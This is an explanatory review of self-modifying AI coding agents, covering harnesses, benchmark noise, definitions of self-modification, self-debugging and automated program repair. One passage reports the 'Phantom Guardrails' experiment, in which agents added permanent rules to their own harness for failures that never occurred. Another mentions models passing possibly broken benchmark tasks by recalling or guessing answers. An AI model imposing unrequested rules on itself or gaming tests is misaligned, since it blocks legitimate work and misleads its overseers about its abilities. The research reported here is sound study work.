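# Self-modifying AI systems, from self-debugging code agents to systems that rewrite their own source code

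## The parts of an AI system that can be changed

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to some part of itself, and those changes affect what it does afterwards. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design more capable successors, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed concrete algorithms in 1987 (Ren, Chen et al., *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Early systems had to search through low-level code or the weights of a neural network, where useful changes are hard to find. Language models made the search much easier because they can read and write ordinary source code, which makes up most of the software around them.

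Most current work starts from a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it act in steps, such as running commands and editing files. Some of these agents only repair other people's software. Others keep notes for later use, rewrite their own program, or retrain their own model.

### Inside a coding agent

The core of the system is the model, a neural network whose outputs depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. After training, the model only takes in text and returns text. It cannot open files or retain information between calls. Most systems in this field do not change the weights, and researchers call a model used this way "frozen".

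The harness, which many papers call the scaffold, is everything that turns the model into an agent. It includes the prompts (standing instructions sent to the model with every task), the tools the model may call, the memory that persists between calls, and the control flow, which is the code that determines what happens next and when to stop. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python and a single tool. The largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million lines of Rust, though most of the code in such products is for safety controls, user interfaces and extensions rather than for solving the task. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found a similar spread among thirteen open-source agents, which had between 0 and 37 tools.

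Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same model, Devstral-2, in two harnesses on the same 500 programming tasks. It solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. People modify the harness while keeping the model frozen because doing so can greatly improve performance, though it can also greatly reduce it, at a small fraction of the cost of training.

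The evaluator is separate from the agent and judges the agent's work or a proposed change to the agent. It may be a test suite, a benchmark, a mathematical proof, another model or a person. The terms can be confusing because programmers also call the software that runs an agent through a benchmark a "harness". Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an agent harness, which wraps a model so that it can act, from an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to score it.

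An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet normally has no access to the training code or computing infrastructure that produced the model. Even researchers who want agents to modify these parts tend not to attempt it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. They say it could in principle rewrite training scripts too, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computation.

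### One bug report, start to finish

Django, a widely used Python framework for websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end with a line break. It checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the final `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a line break at the end. Replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end, fixes the bug. OpenAI printed the bug report and its fix in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One complication is that the same faulty line occurs twice in the file, once for usernames in plain English letters and once for usernames in any alphabet.

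The starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has only two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and edits files. For this task, the harness first sends the model the location of the code, the bug report and instructions for running the project's tests. The model replies with a command, such as a search for "UsernameValidator". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then uses the tools to view `validators.py`, edit the pattern and run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again. When the model stops calling tools, the harness compares the old files with the new ones, and the agent submits the difference as its patch.

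An agent could apply the same steps and the same two tools to its own harness instead of Django, because the harness is also a folder of source files with tests one could run. Zhang and colleagues build their system on this observation. They define a coding agent as a code repository powered by frozen models, and self-improvement as a coding task on the agent's own repository. In ten of the 25 tasks in the *AgentSWE* benchmark (2026), a coding agent has to extend an existing agent, such as Claude Code, Aider or OpenHands, and the graders then test the result on cases the coding agent has not seen. Whether such an edit counts as self-modification depends on whose code it changes and whether the change lasts, as discussed in the next section.

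### A notation for the parts

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, give a notation that separates the editable parts:

A = (S, H, θ)

A is the agent at a given moment. S is its stored assets: memories, written procedures (often called skills), tools, and the instructions and background information it loads when it works. H is the architecture of the harness, the code that controls the order of steps, when to stop, and how cooperating agents divide the work. θ (theta) is the model's weights. In everyday use, "harness" covers both S and H. Ren and colleagues use this coarser division and write the agent as (θ, Σ), where Σ includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

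Suppose an agent working on the Django bug corrects the first faulty line, misses the second, and fails the task. The lesson, roughly "look for other copies of a bug before finishing", could go into S as a note that the agent reads before its next task, or as an improved editing tool that reports how often a piece of text occurs in the file. It could go into H as a required step that searches for duplicates before the agent submits a patch. A training run could also use the failed attempt, along with many others, to adjust θ, but then nobody could point to where the lesson is stored. Zhou and colleagues order the three by depth, where a deeper change can affect more later decisions and is harder to trace or undo. Most research so far has focused on the shallower parts. Of the 108 methods in their survey, 51 mainly change S, 43 mainly change H, and 14 mainly change θ.

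The conversation from the Django task falls under none of the three letters. It affects what the model does during the task, and the harness normally discards it afterward.

### How benchmarks score agents

Claims that an agent has improved are nearly always based on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks. Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in this field.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issue reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates from an older benchmark and removed the defective ones. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is checked with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, to catch patches that break something else. A task counts as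 solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) grades patches in the same way but has harder tasks. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and excludes trivial edits; the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Polyglot, published by the developer of the coding agent Aider, covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in one file. On its public leaderboard, agents get two attempts and see the test results after the first. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt, so their Polyglot figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

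Both SWE-bench sets have serious defects. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the issue report never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. Models have also seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix exactly when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too. By then, the best models' scores on the public part of Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A broken task lowers the scores of an agent's old and new versions alike, so these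 defects affect a comparison between versions on the same tasks less than they affect any single score.

If benchmark scores decide which changes a self-modifying system keeps, it ends up with changes that suit those particular tasks and may not help with others. The usual precaution is a held-out test, a set of tasks used only to measure the result. Similarly, Deng and colleagues keep 858 of their tasks private to check whether agents have overfitted to the public ones.

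The gap between an agent's gains on the tasks used to guide its changes and its gains on other tasks can be large. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide its changes. The agent's score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, but its score on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which had not guided the changes, went from 64.0% to 63.3%. These are averages over three runs, and the researchers were promoting a rival method, but held-out tests are meant to detect this pattern.

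### Why small test sets give noisy scores

Sixty tasks is a small number. Treat them as a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and suppose the agent would solve a share p of the whole pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is then

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of tasks. For a score of 86% on 60 tasks this gives √(0.86 × 0.14 / 60) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points. Two standard errors in each direction cover about 95% of cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 77% and 95%.

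That range is wide compared with the differences such scores are used to measure. In the same experiment ELITE, the rival method, reached 85.6% on the 60 tasks, and a third system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scored 2.7 points higher, at 88.3%. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores of this size is about 6.3 points, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which system is better. That standard error is a little too high for these scores, since all the systems faced the same tasks and a hard task lowers every system's score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore recommends comparing agents task by task, because the matched differences vary less than the raw scores. Averaging over several runs also helps, but it cannot make the 60 tasks more representative of the pool.

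Adding tasks reduces the standard error, but slowly. At the same score, it is about 11 points with 10 tasks and about 1.6 with 500. Each task is also expensive, because an agent has to complete a full session of reading, editing and testing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests every new version on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. It raises the total to 60 tasks for versions that pass and to 200 for the most promising.

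Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with identical settings. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not eliminate the variation, because small numerical differences in the computing hardware and software are enough to change the course of a run. They conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from a single run may be due to luck alone. This is a particular problem for a system that tries dozens of changes and keeps whichever scores highest, since it will tend to select lucky runs.

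### The loop that later methods share

However much they differ, nearly all the methods for changing an agent run through the same four steps: propose a change, apply it, judge the result, and keep or discard it. Zhou and colleagues write this in symbols. The agent in its current form, Aₜ, works on a task and leaves behind a record of its actions, τₜ, and some feedback, fₜ, such as test results. An update procedure U turns these into a candidate for the next version:

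Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

The tilde marks the candidate as provisional. If the evaluator accepts the candidate, it becomes Aₜ₊₁. Otherwise, the agent stays unchanged, so Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ.

For the agent that missed Django's second faulty line, the proposal might be the editing tool that counts duplicates. Applying it means editing the tool's source file in a copy of the agent's repository, so that the original survives if the edit goes wrong. Judging it could mean running the altered copy on a set of tasks and comparing its score with the original's, though both scores are noisy.

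The last two steps can be done in different ways, and a system may keep a new version that is no better than the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every new version that compiles and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, and uses the scores to decide which stored version to build on next. ELITE, the method of Ren, Rong and colleagues, accepts a new version if the program loads, handles a tool call correctly and completes a basic run, without running any benchmark tasks inside the loop. In one sequence of ten rounds, it accepted five updates. When the researchers scored these afterwards, they found that two had made the agent worse.

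## Where using tools ends and self-modification begins

### One fault and five responses

Suppose a coding agent has an edit tool that replaces every occurrence of a phrase in a file. To give database connections more time, the agent uses it to change `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 90`. The same line occurs again further down, where it controls how long users stay logged in. The tool changes both lines, and a test of the login code fails. The agent, or the people who run it, could respond in five ways.

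The simplest fix is to repair the damaged file. The agent reads the test failure, finds the second line and changes it back to 30. This is self-debugging, in which an agent runs its own code, reads the errors and revises the code. It changes only the software the agent is working on, which Zhou and colleagues write as z. The agent's stored assets S, harness H and weights θ do not change, so the tool will damage the next such file in the same way.

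The agent could also write a note for next time, such as "the edit tool replaces every match, so include the surrounding lines". If the harness loads that note in later work, the agent has changed part of S. This is the first response in which the system changes itself, because the note remains after the agent has finished with the file and affects its later behaviour. The effect is unreliable, because the harness has to load the note at the right moment and the model has to follow it.

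Building a new tool is more dependable. The agent could write a script that counts the matches and makes no edit when there is more than one. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes such tools during a task. It starts with only the command line, and after every step a message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. One reason to replace `sed`, the standard text-editing command, is that it reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, so the agent may carry on as if it had fixed the bug. The agent's own edit tool prints a warning in that case. It still seems to have the fault in this example, though, because the part of its code printed in the paper calls Python's `replace` function, which changes every match in the chosen range of lines.

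A patch to the harness, the code that carries out the model's commands, is a deeper change. The agent could add a check that returns an error for any edit with more than one match. The check would run on every edit, whether or not the model has read a note about it, so a mistake in the check would also affect every edit.

Finally, a training run could use records of many good and bad edits to adjust θ until the model tends to look for repeated phrases without a reminder. This would change the model, but if a company's engineers ran the training, the engineers would be the ones who changed it.

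Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish tool use from self-modification by whether the agent itself changes. The criticism that led to the change can come from the model or from an outside tool, so an agent can run compilers and test suites without modifying itself. Login code that an agent repairs may stay in use for years, but the repair isn't self-modification because the code is part of a website, not the agent.

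### Four criteria and two formulas

Zhou and colleagues use four criteria to decide whether a coding agent is "self-evolving", their term for self-modification that helps:

1. Update target: the change affects an identifiable part of the agent, in S, H or θ.
2. Update source: the system generates the change from its own coding experience, such as test results or records of its actions.
3. Update reuse: the agent keeps the change and actually uses it in later work, either in the same task or in another.
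4. Capability improvement: the changed agent is more capable, reliable or efficient than the old one under comparable conditions.

A note that the harness saves but never loads fails on reuse. A note that the harness loads may still make no difference, because the model might have acted that way anyway. To measure this, they compare the old and new agents in the same situation x:

δₜ(x) = d( π′(· | x), π(· | x) )

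Here π(· | x) gives the probability of each action the old agent might take next, and π′(· | x) gives the same for the new agent. The distance d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Say the old agent edits a repeated phrase at once 90% of the time and first looks for other copies 10% of the time. With the note, those figures become 30% and 70%. Then δ = ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1.

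A change in behaviour may be for the worse, so a second formula gives the expected gain:

ΔJₜ = E[ s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B) ]

The score s measures how well an agent does on task q with budget B, and E is the average over tasks drawn from a distribution D. Both agents need the same budget, because extra attempts alone would make a new version look better. D should match the claim being tested, so a note about one project needs tasks from that project, and a general rule about debugging needs tasks from many projects.

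Suppose repeated phrases matter in 5% of tasks, and the note raises the share of those tasks solved from 40% to 80%. In the other 95%, it distracts the agent slightly, and the share solved falls from 70% to 68%. Although the note doubles the success rate on the tasks it was meant for, it raises the overall rate by only 0.05 × 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. A 500-task benchmark, with a standard error of about two points, could not detect that gain. Something like this may have happened with CTIM-Rover, which added memories of past tasks to an existing repair agent. It did no better than the agent without them, and its developers suspected that irrelevant memories were distracting the model.

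The criterion about targets also applies to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms by having language models rewrite candidate programs over many rounds. Zhou and colleagues count this as task solving, despite its resemblance to self-modification, because the candidates are answers to a user's problem. Finding a better one does not by itself change AlphaEvolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a similar search but counts as self-modification because its candidates are coding agents, and one of them makes the next round of edits. AlphaEvolve's search would also count if the program it improved were part of AlphaEvolve, such as its search code or the software that trains its models.

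### Three places to draw the line

Researchers disagree about how much has to change before "self-modification" applies. They use three dividing lines, which classify the five responses differently.

| Response | Any retained change counts | Only code or weights count | Only an editable improver counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the file | No | No | No |
| Write a note | Yes | No | Only if the note guides later self-changes |
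| Build a tool | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent also uses the tool on itself |
| Patch the harness | Yes | Yes | Only if the patched agent writes later patches |
| Retrain the model | Yes, if the system runs the training | Yes, if the system runs the training | Only if the new model shapes later training |

Ren and colleagues take the broadest view, which includes any durable change to the weights or scaffold caused by the agent's own activity. The argument for this view is that text largely controls what a frozen model does. One sentence in a standing prompt can affect every decision, while a thousand lines of new code may never run. But this view makes the category very broad. Zhou and colleagues list 14 commercial and open-source products that keep some agent state between steps or sessions, and 11 of them change only assets such as memories and skills. On this view, a coding assistant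 that records a user's preference for tabs over spaces has modified itself. That is true, but it puts the assistant in the same class as a program that rewrites its own control flow.

One way to separate tool use from self-modification is to count only changes to code and weights as self-modification. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on a system that rewrites its own harness, gives the best argument for treating code differently from text. Code can express any computation, so editing it can produce every change that editing a text file can, and many more. Code also takes effect each time it runs, whereas a model may lose track of a written instruction in a long conversation. But this distinction depends on where an instruction is stored. Many harnesses keep their prompts inside source files, and many skills combine written instructions with scripts. If the note about repeated phrases were stored in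 a Python string instead of a memory file, writing it would count as self-modification, even though the model would read the same text.

The strictest test for self-modification is whether a system changes its improver, the part that proposes, judges and applies changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that repeated optimization is not enough. The systems that meet this test are the ones that matter for I. J. Good's argument about machines designing better machines, since an agent that collects notes under a fixed rule never gets better at collecting them. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes the purest example, a theoretical program that can replace even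 the routine it uses to search for rewrites.

In practice, though, an improver can be partly editable. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides an agent's work into tasks from users and tasks in which it must modify itself after a failure. Because one agent does both, any change to it also changes the system that makes later modifications. By that reasoning, the Darwin Gödel Machine passes the strict test. But its agents cannot edit the rules for storing agents and choosing which to build on, which Zhang and colleagues fixed. Hyperagents, a later design, make more of the improver editable. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that something must always stay fixed for a while, because judging a change requires a standard that stays the same during the judgement. Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of a current AI system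 revising its own standard.

The strict line therefore describes recursive self-improvement better than it defines self-modification, though even that usage is unsettled. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to methods that revise memories and skills as well as those that rewrite code. For self-modification, the broad line is the most practical, provided that anyone claiming it states which part of the system changed.

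### Whether a harmful rewrite counts

The fourth criterion of Zhou and colleagues makes improvement part of the definition. This is useful because developers like to call their systems "self-evolving", and the criterion requires them to show that the evolution helped. It also excludes systems that merely accumulate files.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decisions, whether or not the result is better. This suits people who study risk, because they most need to count the harmful cases. In 15 of 60 runs of an experiment called Phantom Guardrails, agents added permanent rules to their harness in response to failures that had never happened. A definition that required improvement would exclude these changes, as well as the two accepted updates that made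 the agent worse in the experiment by Ren, Rong and colleagues.

The criterion is also hard to apply in practice. Whether an update helped depends on the tasks, the budget and chance, so the same edit could count as self-modification on one benchmark and not on another. Zhou and colleagues do not always apply the criterion themselves. Their list of products requires only a documented way of retaining state, and elsewhere they write that a retained mechanism shows that evolution occurred, while testing shows whether it improved the agent. It is clearer to separate the two in this way, using "self-modification" for what happened to the system and "self-improvement" for a further claim that needs evidence.

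### What "self" refers to

Koch argues that nobody can say whether a system modified itself until they have stated where it ends. If the system is the retrained model alone, an outside trainer modified it. If it also includes the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) and whatever starts the training runs, the larger system modified itself. Both descriptions are correct, but widening the boundary gives the model no new abilities. Switching boundaries halfway through an argument about self-modification is a mistake.

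In their experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues don't count the surrounding search process as part of the agent's own code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents both when they edited their code and when they took the test. On Polyglot, Claude did the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini took the test. The two models shared only the harness, so the "self" in that experiment is code that two different models ran. The new harness made o3-mini better at programming exercises, but its higher score is only indirect evidence that the harness made Claude better at editing harnesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume better coding scores mean better self-modification.

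### Hard cases

Text in the current conversation is the easiest of these to classify, since the harness normally discards it after the task. Ren and colleagues count it as passing execution state. But if the harness saves a summary for later tasks, that summary is a retained change.

Tools that an agent makes during a task fall between tool use and self-modification. One that Xia and colleagues print, a reader for library catalogue records, is stored in the computer's temporary folder and helps the agent with the rest of a single bug report. Zhou and colleagues count such tools, since their third criterion allows reuse within a single task. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold updates as changes meant to last beyond a task, which would exclude a throwaway tool. They differ on how long a change must last to count as "retained". A tool that lasts for hundreds of steps shapes the agent's later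 behaviour, which is a reason to count it, as long as nobody presents it as something the agent learned permanently.

When a different agent writes the patch, whether this counts as self-modification depends on Koch's boundary. Zhou, Yu and colleagues sort methods by whether the change comes from the agent itself, a separate "teacher" that studies the agent's records, or both, and they treat all three as self-improvement. In *MOSS*, an external coding agent writes the new code, while the rest of the system gathers the failures, requests the patch, tests it and installs it. It makes sense to say that this whole system modifies itself, even though the agent that failed never edits its own source code. If a developer asks Claude Code to repair OpenHands, by contrast, one agent modifies another, because OpenHands has no part in starting, writing or judging the change.

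When an agent edits a copy of itself and the copy runs as its successor, it is unclear what has been modified. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the parent agent untouched in its archive, so no individual agent has changed. ELITE, the method of Ren, Rong and colleagues, makes several exploratory children from the same parent, each with one focused change. The instructions forbid them to alter the tests or the code that runs the evolution. It would be odd to exclude these systems, because people change ordinary software in much the same way, by editing the files and restarting the program. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) points out that a change is traceable only if some structure survives it. Here the surviving structure is the lineage, which is the chain of versions together with the process that runs them. The lineage modifies itself only when a new version takes over the work or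 becomes the starting point for further edits.

Human approval does not alter what changed or who proposed it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, drafts memories and skills from past sessions but applies them only if the user agrees. Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory files directly and lets the user edit them afterwards. Both produce their own updates, but they differ in how much control the user has. Approval matters more for claims that a system improved on its own. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

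The hardest case is a model that writes training code for the next model. Its own weights never change, and the new model may share none of them. Ren and colleagues would accept an indirect route, in which a model's activity produces the data or feedback that a separate training program uses to update it, but writing a training script for a different model is further removed. Koch would count this as self-modification only if the system included the training process. In an AI company, that system consists of the model, the computers and usually the staff who choose which runs to start. The company's development process modifies itself, and the model contributes to it. A script that trains an unrelated image classifier is ordinary task code, but the model's contribution becomes recursive if its successor goes on to write the training code for the model after that.

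### What a count of methods can show

Zhou and colleagues had collected 108 methods by September 2026, nearly half of which mainly change stored assets. Two of the methods date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, although the third quarter of 2026 was still incomplete. Methods that mainly change the model's weights fell from eight of the 25 in 2025 to six of the 75 in 2026. None of the 14 products publicly documents a way to update its model's weights from a user's repository. Companies do train new models, but a new release rarely reflects what happened in any one user's project.

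These figures describe a hand-picked collection, so they don't show how fast the whole field is growing. The catalogue records no venue beyond a preprint server for 73 of the papers, though such records often lag behind publication. The count also depends on how self-modification is defined. Counting only changes to code and weights would exclude most of the methods that store memories and skills, and strictly requiring an editable improver would leave far fewer papers.

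Each method is counted only once, under its main target, which hides methods that combine targets. CODESKILL, for example, trains one model to write and manage skills for a second, frozen agent. It counts as a change to assets even though its central step is a training run. The count also doesn't measure how well the methods work. A method that gains one point counts the same as one that gains thirty, whether or not anyone tested it on held-out tasks.

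## Debugging and repairing code outside the system

Most of the work coding agents do changes only task code, the program a user wants written or fixed, and leaves the agent unchanged. In self-debugging, the agent fixes a program it has just written, while program repair usually means fixing someone else's code. Both matter for self-modification because an agent's harness is also a program with bugs to fix.

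### Searching for patches before language models

Automated program repair is older than language models. In 2009, Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced GenProg, which searched for repairs to C programs. It needed the program's source code, at least one test that failed because of the bug, and some tests that passed. GenProg made many copies of the program and altered each at random, for example by deleting a statement or inserting one copied from elsewhere in the program. It concentrated these changes on the lines that ran during the failing test. It then scored each copy by the tests it passed, combined and altered the best copies again, and stopped when one passed every test.

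GenProg had no model of what a program was for, and it never wrote new statements, so it could fix a bug only if the statements it needed already existed somewhere in the code. Even so, its developers reported in 2012 that it had patched 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, for about $8 each. The count of 55 didn't hold up well, for a reason that still affects repair by language models.

### The self-debugging loop

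A language model can read an error message and propose a change that addresses it, so it needs far fewer guesses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, set out the basic loop, which needs no extra training:

1. Generate a program z₀ from the task description q.
2. Run the program, on tests if there are any.
3. Stop if it passes. If there are no tests, ask the model whether the program is correct, and stop if it answers yes.
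4. Otherwise write feedback. This can be the error message, the model's own explanation of the code, or both.
5. Give the model the task, the program and the feedback, take its revised program zᵢ₊₁, and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Chen and colleagues allowed ten rounds, but most successful repairs needed three or fewer.

In one example, the model has to write a database query that lists customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. Its first query joins the two conditions with OR, so it returns customers who have either. The model explains the query in words, compares the explanation with the question, and finds that they don't match. It changes OR to AND, but the new query returns nothing, because each row describes one order and no order has two statuses. On the third try, the model writes two separate queries and keeps the customers who appear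 in both results. Programmers call finding mistakes by explaining code "rubber duck debugging", after the habit of explaining code line by line to a toy duck.

Explanation alone helped much less than running the code. The table shows the percentage of problems that Codex and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, solved with the best feedback format in each case.

| Task | Model | First draft | Debugging without running tests | Debugging with test results |
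|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C++ to Python | Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| Translating C++ to Python | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Short Python exercises | Codex | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Short Python exercises | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

The translation gains are probably overstated, because the model was given all ten tests for each problem and then scored on the same tests. For the Python exercises it was given only one test of three, so those gains of eight or nine points are better evidence that the programs improved. On the database questions, which had no tests, GPT-4 gained only 0.4 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first drafts when they judged their own code. Codex's score on the Python exercises fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when its only feedback was its own judgment of whether the code was right.

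### Repair or a fresh attempt

Every round of debugging takes another model call, which could instead be used to generate a new draft. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested which works better. They generated 50 drafts per problem and up to 25 repairs for each failed draft, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets from this pool to estimate how well different strategies would have done. They compared each repair strategy with independent drafts, keeping the total number of programs the same. For instance, they compared ten drafts with one repair each to 20 drafts with no repairs.

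The gains were small and uneven. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 with repair beat fresh drafts by up to 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only when it started from many drafts. How the budget was split between drafts and repairs mattered a lot. For GPT-4, ten drafts with one repair each solved 5% more problems than fresh drafts alone, but two drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer. One good explanation is that a varied set of drafts is more likely to contain one that is nearly right.

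Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at working out what was wrong with the code, and tested this by changing who wrote the feedback. When a stronger model explained the error to a weaker one, repair beat writing fresh drafts at every budget. In a small study with human programmers, 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed when it used its own explanations and 52.6% when it used the programmers', so GPT-4 could often write the fix once somebody else had found the fault.

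### Ten programs spent two ways

A small calculation shows when repair should win. Suppose the budget allows ten programs. One option is ten fresh attempts. The other is five attempts, each followed by one repair if it fails. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt passes and r the chance that a repair of a failed attempt passes. If all the attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success are

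fresh attempts: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

attempts with repair: 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − r)]⁵

The second is larger exactly when r is larger than p. In other words, repair wins if fixing a failed program is more likely to work than starting again. With some assumed rates:

| Assumed case | p | r | Ten fresh attempts | Five attempts, one repair each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repairer | 10% | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Poor repairer | 10% | 5% | 65% | 54% |
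| Easy problem | 50% | 40% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard problem | 2% | 6% | 18% | 34% |

The choice of method hardly matters on the easy problem, where both nearly always work, but on the hard one a modest ability to repair almost doubles the chance of success. Olausson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, whose largest relative gain, up to 34%, came on competition-level problems. They also found that p and r tend to rise and fall together, which is why they could not predict where repair would help.

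The independence assumption overstates the benefit of repair. In the "good repairer" case, it implies that two drafts with four repairs each would do better still, at 86%. But the experiment found that concentrating repairs on a few drafts wastes them. Repairs of the same draft tend to fail together because they inherit its mistakes, such as a wrong reading of the problem.

Repair compares better with fresh drafts on newer models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) repeated the comparison on four later models and found that repair matched or beat fresh drafts for all but the smallest, which has 8 billion weights. Repair also used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens, the pieces of text by which model providers charge. With repair, a 70-billion-weight model solved 2.4 percentage points more problems using less than half the tokens. However, the repairs ran with the deliberate randomness in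 the model's output turned off, while the fresh drafts needed it on, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the error messages. A strategy called REx decides at each step whether to use the next model call for a repair or a new draft.

### Repair across a whole repository

These experiments used short, self-contained problems and gave the program every test it needed. An agent fixing a real project has to find the fault among thousands of files, usually with only a bug report as a guide. It still uses the self-debugging loop, but has to write its own failing test, typically a small script that reproduces the bug.

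Developers have organised this work in many ways, several of which Zhou and colleagues describe. Debug2Fix lets the model use an interactive debugger, so it can watch the program run instead of guessing from an error message. Trae Agent generates several candidate patches, discards the weak ones and selects among the rest, which is a return to making fresh attempts, on a larger scale. Agentless makes the model follow a fixed sequence of locating the bug, repairing it and validating the fix. When it appeared in 2024, its results were competitive with those of agents that choose their own steps.

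By late 2026, faulty tasks and leaked answers had left the standard benchmarks of little use for measuring how well the best agents debug and repair code. Even the top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is suspiciously high. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. If that is right, the top model must have passed some of them, perhaps because their tests were lenient or because it guessed what they required.

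### Security flaws

People have let agents repair security flaws with little supervision, at least in competitions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven systems worked without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11.

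In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software over six months, with people reviewing each patch before submission. CodeMender also rewrites code that has no known flaw, to prevent a whole class of flaws. In the image library libwebp, for example, it added annotations that make the compiler check for reads and writes past the end of a block of memory.

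Security flaws suit automatic repair because many come with an input that crashes the program, which serves as a clear test. But a patch can block that input without fixing the underlying flaw, which a slightly different input can still trigger.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The same hope of removing a class of bugs led to one of the largest documented rewrites by agents, that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner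 works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release Claude model, but the code and its test results are public.

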